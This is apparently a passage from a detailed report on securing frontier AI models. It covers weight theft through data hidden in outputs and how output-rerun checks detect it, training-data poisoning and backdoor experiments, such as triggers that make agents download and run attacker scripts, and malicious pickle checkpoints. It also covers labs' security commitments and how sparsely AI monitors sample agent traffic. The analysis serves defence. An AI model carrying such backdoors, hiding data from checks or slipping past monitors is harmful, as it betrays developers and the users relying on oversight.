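If the daily chance of detection is 0.1%, the developer takes 1,000 days on average to notice the copying. Brown and colleagues chose a low figure because they expected thieves to keep their activity low. At 2%, the average is 50 days, close to Microsoft's seven weeks, and the thief's chance of copying compressed weights out through a text service before being noticed falls from 83% to 2%. Better detection would help a text service a great deal but would do little for a service that also sends pictures, because the copying could take only four days.

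The calculation probably overestimates the thief's chance of success. It assumes the daily chance of detection is the same however much data the thief sends, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, and it ignores the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's machines, which somebody might notice. Compressing the weights 32-fold leaves half a bit per parameter. The small Qwen model had already lost eight points on the exam at 0.58 bits, so the stolen model might be noticeably worse than the original.

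### Marking the weights

Brown and colleagues also tried to make theft harder with extra training designed to make a model less compressible. This raised the difficulty of compression by only 3% to 10%, which at best would extend a 27-day copy to 30 days.

Another idea, from Shlegeris (2023), is to keep rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces copied on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could undo much of this with linear algebra. In their test on a single layer, a little more training got the layer working again, though recovering a whole model this way looked much harder.

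They preferred a forensic watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that records where and when the developer made each copy. Each data centre would get a differently marked copy, so the developer could tell where a stolen file came from. Their mark held 128 bits, and computing it for one layer took a tenth of a second on an Nvidia A100 chip. They could still read all of it after the model had further training on 1.2 million tokens.

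The watermark takes so few resources that developers might as well use it, but it doesn't slow a theft or alert anyone to one. The developer can read it only after obtaining the stolen weights. That can happen when somebody posts them online, as with the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, but a state that runs the model in secret never has to release them. Brown and colleagues also didn't test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose. Their method of repairing a compressed model uses about 800 times as much training as the mark had to survive in the test, so a thief who used it might erase the mark unintentionally.

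### Checking that the model wrote the answer

Rinberg and colleagues worked on detecting hidden data in the answers themselves. For each token, a language model gives every possible choice a probability, and the software picks one using random numbers. Those numbers come from a short starting value called a seed. If the developer records the seed, another machine can repeat the calculation and should pick the same token, so an answer with hidden data in it won't match. The check works like this:

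1. A gateway between the model and its customers records each question, answer and seed.
2. A separate, isolated server picks some of the answers at random and reruns them with a trusted copy of the model.
3. The security team investigates answers that the model was very unlikely to have produced.

The rerun doesn't match perfectly even when nobody has interfered, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could have come out differently without interference, and a thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in those tokens. Checking the answers takes less compute than generating them because the server can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, which is typically three to ten times faster, and because only a sample needs checking.

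Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 questions from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, the check left less than 0.5% of the output usable for hidden data, which would slow copying at least 200-fold. Copying a 1 TB model out of a service that sends about 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

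The baseline in that comparison is a thief who can use the whole output. Brown and colleagues assumed that a thief could use at most 10% of it. Relative to that baseline, the slowdown is closer to 20-fold, though this estimate is rough because the papers measure the share differently. A 20-fold slowdown would still lengthen the 188-day theft from a text service to about ten years.

The 0.5% is meant as an upper limit, and a real thief would probably manage less. But the experiments used ordinary questions, and a thief could look for questions that leave the model more freedom, which the paper leaves for later work. The method also assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the records or the checking server and has no other way to get the weights out of the building.

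False alarms could be a bigger practical problem. The paper's abstract puts their rate at under 1%, while the main text puts it at 0.01%. A lab that checks 100 million tokens a day would get up to a million false flags daily at the first rate and 10,000 at the second. In either case, software would have to combine the flags by customer, machine or period before a person looked at them. Rinberg and colleagues leave the method to each security team because it depends on how the thief spreads the data.

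Anthropic, where one of the paper's researchers works, has since built a similar system. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, by October 2026 a prototype was running on its production systems and checking that outputs came from a specific set of weights. The company also began signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic's *Previous goals* gives the purpose as detecting attackers who modify a model after training. The same kind of check could limit the data hidden in outputs, but a system designed to detect a swapped model may not be sensitive enough to detect a few altered words.

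### What a limit on outgoing data doesn't stop

All these times are for data that leaves over a network. A person who carries out a 2 TB drive and delivers it a day later has moved the model at an average of 185 Mbit/s, and no egress limit applies. Neither Brown and colleagues nor Rinberg and colleagues include physical theft in their calculations.

Egress limits also do little for small files:

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
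|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | 10 KB | Under a tenth of a second |
| A million human comparisons of answers | 8 GB | 18 hours |
| Model with 30 billion parameters, at one byte each | 30 GB | Under 3 days |
| The 2 TB model | 2 TB | 185 days |
| Text corpus of 15 trillion tokens | 60 TB | 15 years |

A cap on outbound data that protects a lab's largest model may therefore leave its smaller ones exposed. To protect its training recipe and human feedback data, the lab has to rely on controlling who can open the files, because they will already have been copied by the time anyone notices unusual traffic.

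The fifteen-year estimate for the corpus is misleading because a thief can skip the text from the public web. If the licensed books and expert-written answers are in the most valuable 1%, copying that 600 GB would take 56 days at 1 Mbit/s. Ordinary lossless compression typically shrinks English text to between a third and a quarter of its size, which reduces the time to two or three weeks. Interrupting the theft also helps less than it does with weights, because the thief can still use the documents that have already arrived.

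Customers don't need access to the training corpus, so once training is over, the developer can disconnect the store from the internet and set an alarm for unusually large reads. This is harder while engineers are still assembling the corpus, because new data keeps arriving and staff are copying it between systems. The developer can still move expert answers and licensed material into a separate store as they arrive, with fewer people allowed in and a much lower cap on copying than the bulk of the web text needs.

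## Tampering with training data and checkpoints

In an attack on integrity, an attacker changes the contents of stored training data or checkpoints, and the next model may then behave in a way the attacker chose. Egress limits don't prevent this, because no data has to leave the developer's systems.

Tampering can require only a tiny change. The best-known experiment, described below, used 250 documents totaling about 420,000 tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 1.7 MB, which takes under 14 seconds to send at 1 Mbit/s, compared with 185 days to copy out the 2 TB model.

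### Where an attacker can make the change

An attacker can poison public web data by posting text on the internet and waiting for a developer's crawler to collect it. This requires no access to the developer's systems, but the attacker can't know which pages the crawler will visit or which ones the filters will discard.

Altering a stored corpus requires write permission, or a stolen login that has it. The intruder's changes bypass the crawler and any filters that have already run.

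Altering a checkpoint changes the model directly, so the attacker doesn't have to rely on training to teach it the intended behaviour. Changing the program that loads the checkpoint also works, because that program controls which weights reach the chips. A checkpoint edit can also require little data. Some published editing methods change a model's output about one subject by replacing a single table of weights *W* with *W* + *uv*ᵀ, where *u* and *v* are lists of numbers. If each list has 16,000 two-byte entries, the attacker can change 256 million weights by bringing in 64 KB. Calculating *u* and *v* requires running the model or a close copy of it, so this method suits an insider or an established intruder.

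### The 250-document experiment

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data to plant one, so a larger corpus would require more poisoned samples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption.

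The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a made-up keyword, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the keyword. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

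The researchers measured how garbled the output was by its perplexity, which is higher the less predictable the text is. A rise of 50 after the keyword meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at all four model sizes, while 100 documents weren't enough. The attack worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, even though the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

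The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that included the trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

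The team chose gibberish, a fairly harmless behaviour, because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and extra training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching trigger. Their largest model is also small by frontier standards. The hypothetical 2 TB model, which has 2 trillion one-byte parameters, is about 150 times as large.

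### Getting poison into the corpus

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting any chosen page into the training corpus, rather than the number of documents, since someone who could guarantee a place for one page could make it longer. This argument is reassuring about outsiders, but not about an intruder who can write to the stored corpus and so add as many pages as they like.

Outsiders have had cheap ways to poison training data since at least 2023. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) describes two of them in guidance on AI data security issued with the NSA, the FBI and other American, British and New Zealand agencies. The first works on datasets that are lists of web addresses instead of files. If the owner of a listed site lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put up different content. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a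 survey of security threats, reports that poisoning 0.01% of the image collection LAION-400M this way would cost about $60. The second targets Wikipedia, which publishes copies of itself on known dates. An attacker who edits pages just before a copy is made can get the changes into it before volunteers undo them. Researchers estimated that this could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia.

Comment sections reach much more of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated posting comments on pages from Common Crawl, a large public web archive, and running the pages through the filters of an open training corpus. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Of the comments they inserted, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering:

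0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who tried pages at random would need roughly 190,000 attempts to place 250 comments. If the attacker tried only pages with comment sections, and the crawler visited all of them, about 6,300 attempts would be enough. The attacker could automate either number of attempts.

But 250 comments are a much smaller dose than 250 of Souly's documents, because the comments averaged under 40 words and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also use a model to rewrite crawled text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The 250-document experiment used gibberish, so its attack may be one of the easier ones to remove.

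### Harmful behaviour and later training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a backdoor that a real attacker would want. The models were agents that typed commands into a computer, and the trigger made them download and run a script from the attacker's web address. The attacker could change that script at any time without touching the model again.

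Researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained each model in three further stages on clean data. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic. With this trigger, the largest model issued a malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the smaller two. A trigger made of rare characters worked on only 10.5% of prompts.

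The most effective documents stated the rule in passing, as if it were a fact, for example in a note about a routine software fix. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent worked on only 3.2% of prompts with the file-path trigger.

A dose of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare characters, and the trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. These documents were short and held only slightly more text in total than Souly's 250, which reliably produced gibberish, but they produced only a weak backdoor for a harmful action. The team didn't try the low dose with the file path, which had worked much better at the full dose. Their experiment also doesn't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this behaviour, because all three models were trained on the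 same amount of text.

Results conflict on whether clean training removes a backdoor:

- Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the effect. Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over another, found the reverse: after clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect and one with 709 million kept under 15%.
- In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, switched off a trigger planted in an earlier round of fine-tuning. In Hu's experiment, preference training with data from the same public collection left the backdoor almost unchanged.
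- *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment with 0.1% poisoned data. Three of the four planted behaviours survived later training, while the one that bypassed safety rules didn't persist as strongly.

The experiments differ in model size, planted behaviour and the stage at which the poison was added, so it is hard to say which difference explains their conflicting results. Until this is known, developers shouldn't rely on later training to undo the effects of a poisoned corpus.

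A saboteur may want a model that is worse at everything, with no trigger. The damage then depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the loss of quality on clean text follows Δ ≈ *C*ε*ᵃ*, where ε is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. An attacker who can rewrite much of the stored corpus can therefore do more of this damage than one who can plant a few hundred pages.

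### Why secrecy controls miss it

Encryption keeps a thief from reading the corpus, but it doesn't stop a program with permission to add data from adding poisoned documents. A rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights doesn't cover edits made in place. Faulty access settings can allow both theft and tampering, as with Microsoft's exposed link, which let visitors replace files as well as read them.

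RAND's security levels don't cover integrity, so a lab could reach a high level for protecting its weights even if hundreds of engineers could edit its training data. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues does cover integrity. It requires all outside data to stay in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people to review whatever the software flags.

The wider field gives the problem less attention. Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter "theft or sabotage" of AI assets as the most important project, but none of their top ten is specifically about training data.

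### Checkpoints that run code

Many checkpoints use a Python format called pickle, long the usual choice in PyTorch, the most popular software for training models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved. One of these instructions makes the loader call a named function, which legitimate files use to recreate tables of weights. An attacker can instead name a function that runs a system command. The command runs as soon as a researcher loads the file, with that researcher's permissions. The attack may leave the weights unchanged, in which case testing the model's answers would not reveal it.

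Safetensors is a safer format than pickle because it has no instruction for calling a function. A safetensors file starts with a short header that lists each table's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest is raw numbers that the loader copies into memory. Newer versions of PyTorch also make old pickle checkpoints safer to load by limiting them, by default, to a short list of approved functions.

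A developer that switches to a safe file format still has to check the code that comes with a model. Many models need a separate program that describes how their layers fit together, and an attacker can hide a command in it. A safe format also protects only the computer that loads the file, so weights that contain a backdoor will still load normally.

### Hashes, signatures and write permission

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, usually 32 bytes, that changes completely if anyone alters a single byte of the file. Checking a file against its hash takes little compute. A single processor core hashing 2 GB per second could process the illustrative 60 TB corpus in about eight hours, and a hundred such cores could do it in five minutes.

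However, if the hash is stored next to the file, an intruder can replace both. A digital signature prevents this because producing a new one requires a secret key, which the developer can keep in separate hardware. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises developers to sign the original data and to have whoever makes a later change sign the new version. It also recommends quantum-resistant signatures. This looks wise after the December 2026 warnings, since an attacker who could forge signatures could make poisoned data appear approved.

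The guidance also recommends an append-only log of changes. One way to build it is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, *entry*ₙ)

Editing an old entry changes every later hash, so anyone who kept a recent hash can detect the edit. Someone outside the data team should keep a recent hash.

Separate write permissions make these checks much harder to get around. The crawler needs permission to add files but not to change existing ones, and a training job only needs to read the corpus. The people who prepare the data shouldn't control the signing key. The storage service can let the training program write each checkpoint file once, then block changes to it for a fixed period, even by administrators.

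The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells developers to verify the data when a training run opens it, and to abort the run and audit everything if the check fails. Stopping is far more disruptive in the sixth week, when thousands of chips would sit idle during the audit, than on the first day. To limit the disruption, a lab can check each piece of the corpus as the run loads it and keep a verified spare copy ready.

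Provenance records list where each document came from, when it arrived and which software filtered it. Thiergart and colleagues add the version of the detector that screened it, so a lab can rescan old data when detectors improve.

A lab can also use these records to work out how far back to go after an attack. If someone altered a checkpoint, the lab returns to the last one that passes the check and loses the training since then. Poison in the corpus is worse, because every checkpoint saved after the model trained on the first poisoned document is suspect, which may be nearly all of them. The guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poison, but Souly and colleagues have since shown that over 20 times as much clean data didn't stop the attack. Training on only clean data after the poison is more promising, though it weakened their language-switching trigger slowly.

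| Defence | Poisoned web page | Altered stored corpus | Altered checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature checks | Help only if a trusted original exists | Detect it | Detect it |
| Separate write permission | No help | Makes it harder | Makes it harder |
| Screening of content | Catches some | Catches some, if repeated after storage | No help |
| File format that can't run code | No help | No help | Stops hidden commands, not altered weights |

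### A signed dataset that was already poisoned

Suppose a developer crawls the web, filters the pages and signs the result, but 250 of the signed documents were already poisoned when the crawler found them. Every later signature check will pass, because it only tests whether the data has changed since the developer signed it.

Better storage security can't solve this case because the problem is what the developer chose to store. "Integrity" covers both the claim that the files are unchanged and the claim that their contents are fit to learn from, but hashes and signatures support only the first. The Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges that a crawled page has no trusted original to compare it with. It suggests accepting content only when it appears on many different sites, but an attacker who posts comments automatically can repeat a claim on thousands of sites. A strict rule would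 also throw out rare, useful documents.

Screening makes poisoning harder but does not prevent it. If an attack needs *n* documents and the filter catches a share *r* of them, the attacker has to plant *n*/(1 − *r*). With a filter that catches 90%, an attack that needs 250 documents requires planting 2,500, which is still not many. The trigger may also be absent from the data. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, 2026) describes models that learned a secret from less than 0.005% of their training tokens, although the secret itself never appeared in the data. Ordinary tests of the finished model do little to reveal poisoning. Hu's poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Thiergart and colleagues say that even the best available detection is not enough against sophisticated attackers.

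The signature is still useful once somebody discovers the poisoned data, because the developer can identify every model trained on that version. Until then, the developer can limit what a backdoor could do by running agents with as few permissions as possible and asking a person to confirm risky commands, as Hu and colleagues recommend. An agent that can't run a downloaded script without approval is much less useful to an attacker, regardless of which document introduced the backdoor.

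## What the labs have promised and how secure they are now

A defence protects nothing until a lab has installed it, and labs publish little about what they have installed. To judge how ready a lab is, an outsider has to compare the security it has reached with some other level. Three comparisons are useful:

- with the level the lab has promised in its published policies
- with the level the law requires
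- with the level the lab's own view of the risk implies, since a company that expects its models to take over AI research soon should also expect the best intelligence services to want them

A lab that keeps its security promise may still be much easier to steal from than one that breaks a more ambitious promise. For example, a company that promises only to keep out hobbyists will easily do so.

### The companies' own frameworks

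Seven American companies have each published a framework for handling severe risks from their models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the latest form of the policy behind the dispute over cloud providers. The others are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, all in versions from 2025. Most of them set a threshold for a dangerous ability and promise better protection for the weights of any model that crosses it. They differ in which attackers that protection should stop:

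| Company and version | What triggers stronger security | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Real help with chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training | Most non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | No class of attacker named |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Separate thresholds for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research | RAND's SL2 for weapons and hacking, SL3 for speeding up AI research, SL4 for automating it |
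| Meta, February 2025 | "High" or "critical" risk from weapons or hacking | Hackers and thieves in general |
| xAI, August 2025 | No trigger: it applies throughout | Motivated non-state attackers |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | High or critical risk score | Most cybercrime groups and insiders at "high"; no class named at "critical" |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Critical ability in weapons, hacking or automated AI research | No class of attacker named |

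Companies revise these documents often, so a promise may have changed since it was published. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to check because it ties its thresholds to RAND's security levels, although it presents those levels as recommendations. It recommends only SL2 for weapons risks, and RAND doesn't expect a company at that level to stop a dishonest employee. Microsoft comes closest to promising SL3 because its commitments cover insiders. At critical risk, Meta promises protection only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so Meta decides how much security it can afford. None of the seven firmly promises to keep out a leading state.

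Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking ability, as ai.rud.is points out. Mythos Preview's ability to find thousands of zero-days therefore didn't by itself require Anthropic to protect the model's weights more strongly, though a thief might want the model for that ability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have such thresholds.

### Why ASL-3 is not SL3

Anthropic's name for its present standard, ASL-3 (short for AI Safety Level 3), looks so much like RAND's SL3 that readers can easily take one for the other. A system at SL3 can likely stop crime syndicates and insiders. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that ASL-3 covers criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It leaves out:

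- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance through new attack methods or a compromised employee
- roughly ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days
- sophisticated insiders

SL3 should therefore stop an engineer with standing access who decides to sell the weights, but ASL-3 does not cover this attacker. Some of Anthropic's controls would still hinder the engineer, though the company doesn't claim they would be enough.

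The February report defines the excluded insiders in two ways. One appendix names people with "persistent access" to systems that process the weights, while a footnote elsewhere adds anyone who can request temporary access. These definitions could differ greatly if Anthropic has replaced persistent access with temporary grants, as it planned to in October 2024. The first would then cover hardly anyone, while the second could cover every engineer who works with the weights.

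The exclusion has grown over time. The first version of the policy, in 2023, aimed to make theft by non-state attackers unlikely and theft by states expensive. By the start of 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only one group of insiders, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's (2026) version history. On 14 May 2025, the company extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

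Anthropic gives its reasons in the policy's changelog. On biological weapons, it worried mainly that many people would get access to an unguarded model. It thought a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing the model hardly changed the risk. On automated AI research, it worried about sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

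The argument about biological weapons is incomplete because one thief can give a model to everyone, as somebody did with Meta's LLaMA. A single employee who published Claude's weights would create the situation that Anthropic feared, however few employees could do it. The argument has also become weaker over time, since a state needs only one copy of a model that is good at hacking.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. In earlier versions, it had committed to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace.

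The policy still includes two promises to delay development, both of which depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risks are contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such a case, it will wait until it can too. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race between companies that reveal little about their security. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safety measure if the burden would be no greater than it was for the competitor, but this doesn't necessarily involve delay.

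thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes a broader complaint about policies like this. He expects labs to adjust any threshold that they cross in a way they consider harmless, and argues that honouring commitments even then is "what commitments are for". He accepts that a company must sometimes loosen a rule, but wants the bar to be much higher when a decision is pending. The May 2025 change, made days before a release, is the kind of case he has in mind, even if Anthropic's reasons were sincere.

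### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most powerful general-purpose models and the hardware they run on. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains what that involves. Companies sign it voluntarily and may show that they comply with the Act in other ways. In 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

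A company that signs has to define which attackers its security should stop, and the list has to include outside non-state attackers and insiders. It must also:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and use confidential computing where appropriate
- run background checks on people with access to the weights
- check its training data for signs of tampering
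- report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

The code comes closer to RAND's SL3 than any of the seven frameworks except perhaps Microsoft's. But it doesn't specify how capable an insider the company must be able to stop, so Anthropic can argue that ASL-3 complies because it covers unsophisticated insiders. The code also exempts any model that is less capable than a published open-weight model. For keeping weights secret, this exemption makes sense, because a thief could download a better model for free. As open-weight models improve, more of the labs' older closed models will become exempt.

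California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights from theft or alteration by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, but it requires developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids materially false statements about compliance. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

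SB 53 thus makes a lab's promises legally binding. The law makes vague or modest promises safer for a lab than ambitious ones, because the state can't punish it for failing to do something it didn't promise. Customers and critics might still hold a weak framework against the lab.

The law's reporting rule covers theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If an intelligence service secretly copied a model and used it for espionage, the developer would apparently have no duty under this rule to tell California, although the EU's code would give it five days to report the same theft to Brussels.

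Anthropic wants Congress to go somewhat further. Its June 2026 proposal for legislation says that developers should publish a safety framework, an account of each major model release, and a risk report at least every six months (Anthropic, 2026). These duties only require publication, and outsiders can learn only a limited amount about the labs' security from what they have published so far. Anthropic has revealed more than most but still left out the numbers and caveats needed to judge its security.

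### What Anthropic's own forecasts imply

Anthropic's policy lists, for each dangerous ability, Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for every frontier developer. For models that can help people who have basic training produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, and Anthropic's own ASL-3 standard goes beyond that recommendation.

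At two higher thresholds it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". A model crosses one of them if it can replace a world-leading specialist in the design of new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's models cross the other, for automated research, in either of two cases:

- They could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
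- AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

For automated research, Anthropic also recommends restricting even the most trusted insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO". ASL-3 does not cover these insiders.

In the May 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems will automate or dramatically accelerate research of this kind as soon as early 2027. Under its main programme of security improvements, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic itself says that security depends on the weakest link, and an attacker could exploit the weaknesses that the unfinished improvements were meant to fix. The public goals include no date for reaching SL4.

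SL4 requires hardware that physically separates the weights from everything else. Anthropic wrote in May that early discussions had left it sceptical that such isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. It also postponed the first phase of its experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September 2026 so that it could use the resources to close more ordinary gaps. These priorities are sensible for a lab whose everyday security still needs work, but by its own forecast, Anthropic may cross the threshold for automated research before it has the protection it recommends for that threshold.

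Anthropic's August 2026 risk report suggests that the threshold is getting closer. The company rated the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in February, and was less confident in its rating because its models had become too capable for its best tests based on research tasks. An unreleased model called Model 2 beat its predecessors on a separate test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. thezvi gives its score as 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. That is well short of replacing all of those researchers, but Model 2 is the kind of model that a rival state would most like to have, and Anthropic protects it at ASL-3.

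If AI agents do much of a lab's research, they become insiders too, with access to sensitive systems and the ability to work all night. Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical development work by January 2027 and have AI search them for signs of theft or sabotage. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor checked every response from the most common agent software in August, but another checked only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. If the second monitor picks requests at random, it has an 18% chance of checking at least one of 100 requests that an agent makes in that traffic (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰).

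### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic names ten notable security controls in its February report. The table adds the threat that each one mainly makes harder:

| Control | Mainly makes harder |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Copying the weights over a network |
| A second employee's approval for access | Theft by one person or with one stolen account |
| Only approved software on staff computers | Malware |
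| Physical security keys for logins | Fake login pages |
| Access only from approved company devices | Use of stolen passwords |
| No writing of weights to outside storage | Stray copies and some thefts |
| Hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts | Use of stolen sessions |
| Separation between parts of the network | Moving from a minor system to a major one |
| Central logs with automatic alarms | Going unnoticed |
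| Refusal of requests from unapproved locations | Use of stolen credentials from elsewhere |

Five of the ten items on the list deal mainly with malware on a laptop or a stolen login. These are the usual first steps for criminals, so the list fits the attackers that ASL-3 covers. It leaves out two important parts of RAND's SL3: regular staff screening, and interfaces that let researchers use the weights without reading them. It also doesn't mention confidential computing, which would help protect against a cloud provider's staff.

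Anthropic has more than a hundred controls, so it may have some that its list of ten omits. In October 2024 it published longer plans, which it called non-binding, that included a programme against insider threats, research tools without direct access to the weights, and sets of fake weights that raise an alarm when somebody touches them. Outsiders can't tell how many of those plans it carried out, or whether the second employee's approval applies to every copy of the weights or only some. The August edition redacts caveats to six of the ten controls, and these may well concern questions like this. Anthropic has a good reason to redact them, because a list of exceptions would help a thief.

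According to ai.rud.is, the August edition also explains why Anthropic expects protection to get harder. The company keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. Its models are improving faster than its defences, which makes the models more attractive to more skilled attackers. It is also making distillation and anonymous use of its models more difficult, which gives rivals more reason to steal the weights. A lab that succeeds in stopping distillation should therefore expect to need better weight security soon afterwards.

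Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-day attacks. This is strong evidence about Anthropic, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness, but much weaker evidence about its competitors, whose networks Anthropic can't inspect. Anthropic also looks better if everyone has the same problem.

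### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's SL3. The newspaper attributed the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the US National Security Council and has looked into how well the two labs protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic replied that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters said it couldn't independently verify the report.

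Outlets around the world reported the story within a day or two, including Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). They add no independent support because they repeat the same findings. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, also reports the rating inconsistently, placing the companies "below" SL3 in the summary and "at or below" it in the text. The difference matters mainly for protection against a lab's own staff.

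Anthropic's objection about access is fair but limited. A reviewer can show that a model's security is below a given level by confirming one serious gap, without seeing the rest of the system. Showing that it has reached that level would require ruling out every serious gap, which is impossible from outside. Lack of access therefore casts more doubt on the claim that the labs are at SL3 than on the claim that they are below it.

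Anthropic says in its risk report that it doesn't defend against sophisticated insiders, whom SL3 includes, so RAND could have reached the lower rating from that report alone. Anthropic had also admitted, in February and August, what the reviews found about state attackers. The reviews mainly add a rating for OpenAI, which has published much less about how well it protects its weights. That rating rests on anonymous sources and reviewers whose access to OpenAI is unclear, so it deserves only moderate confidence.

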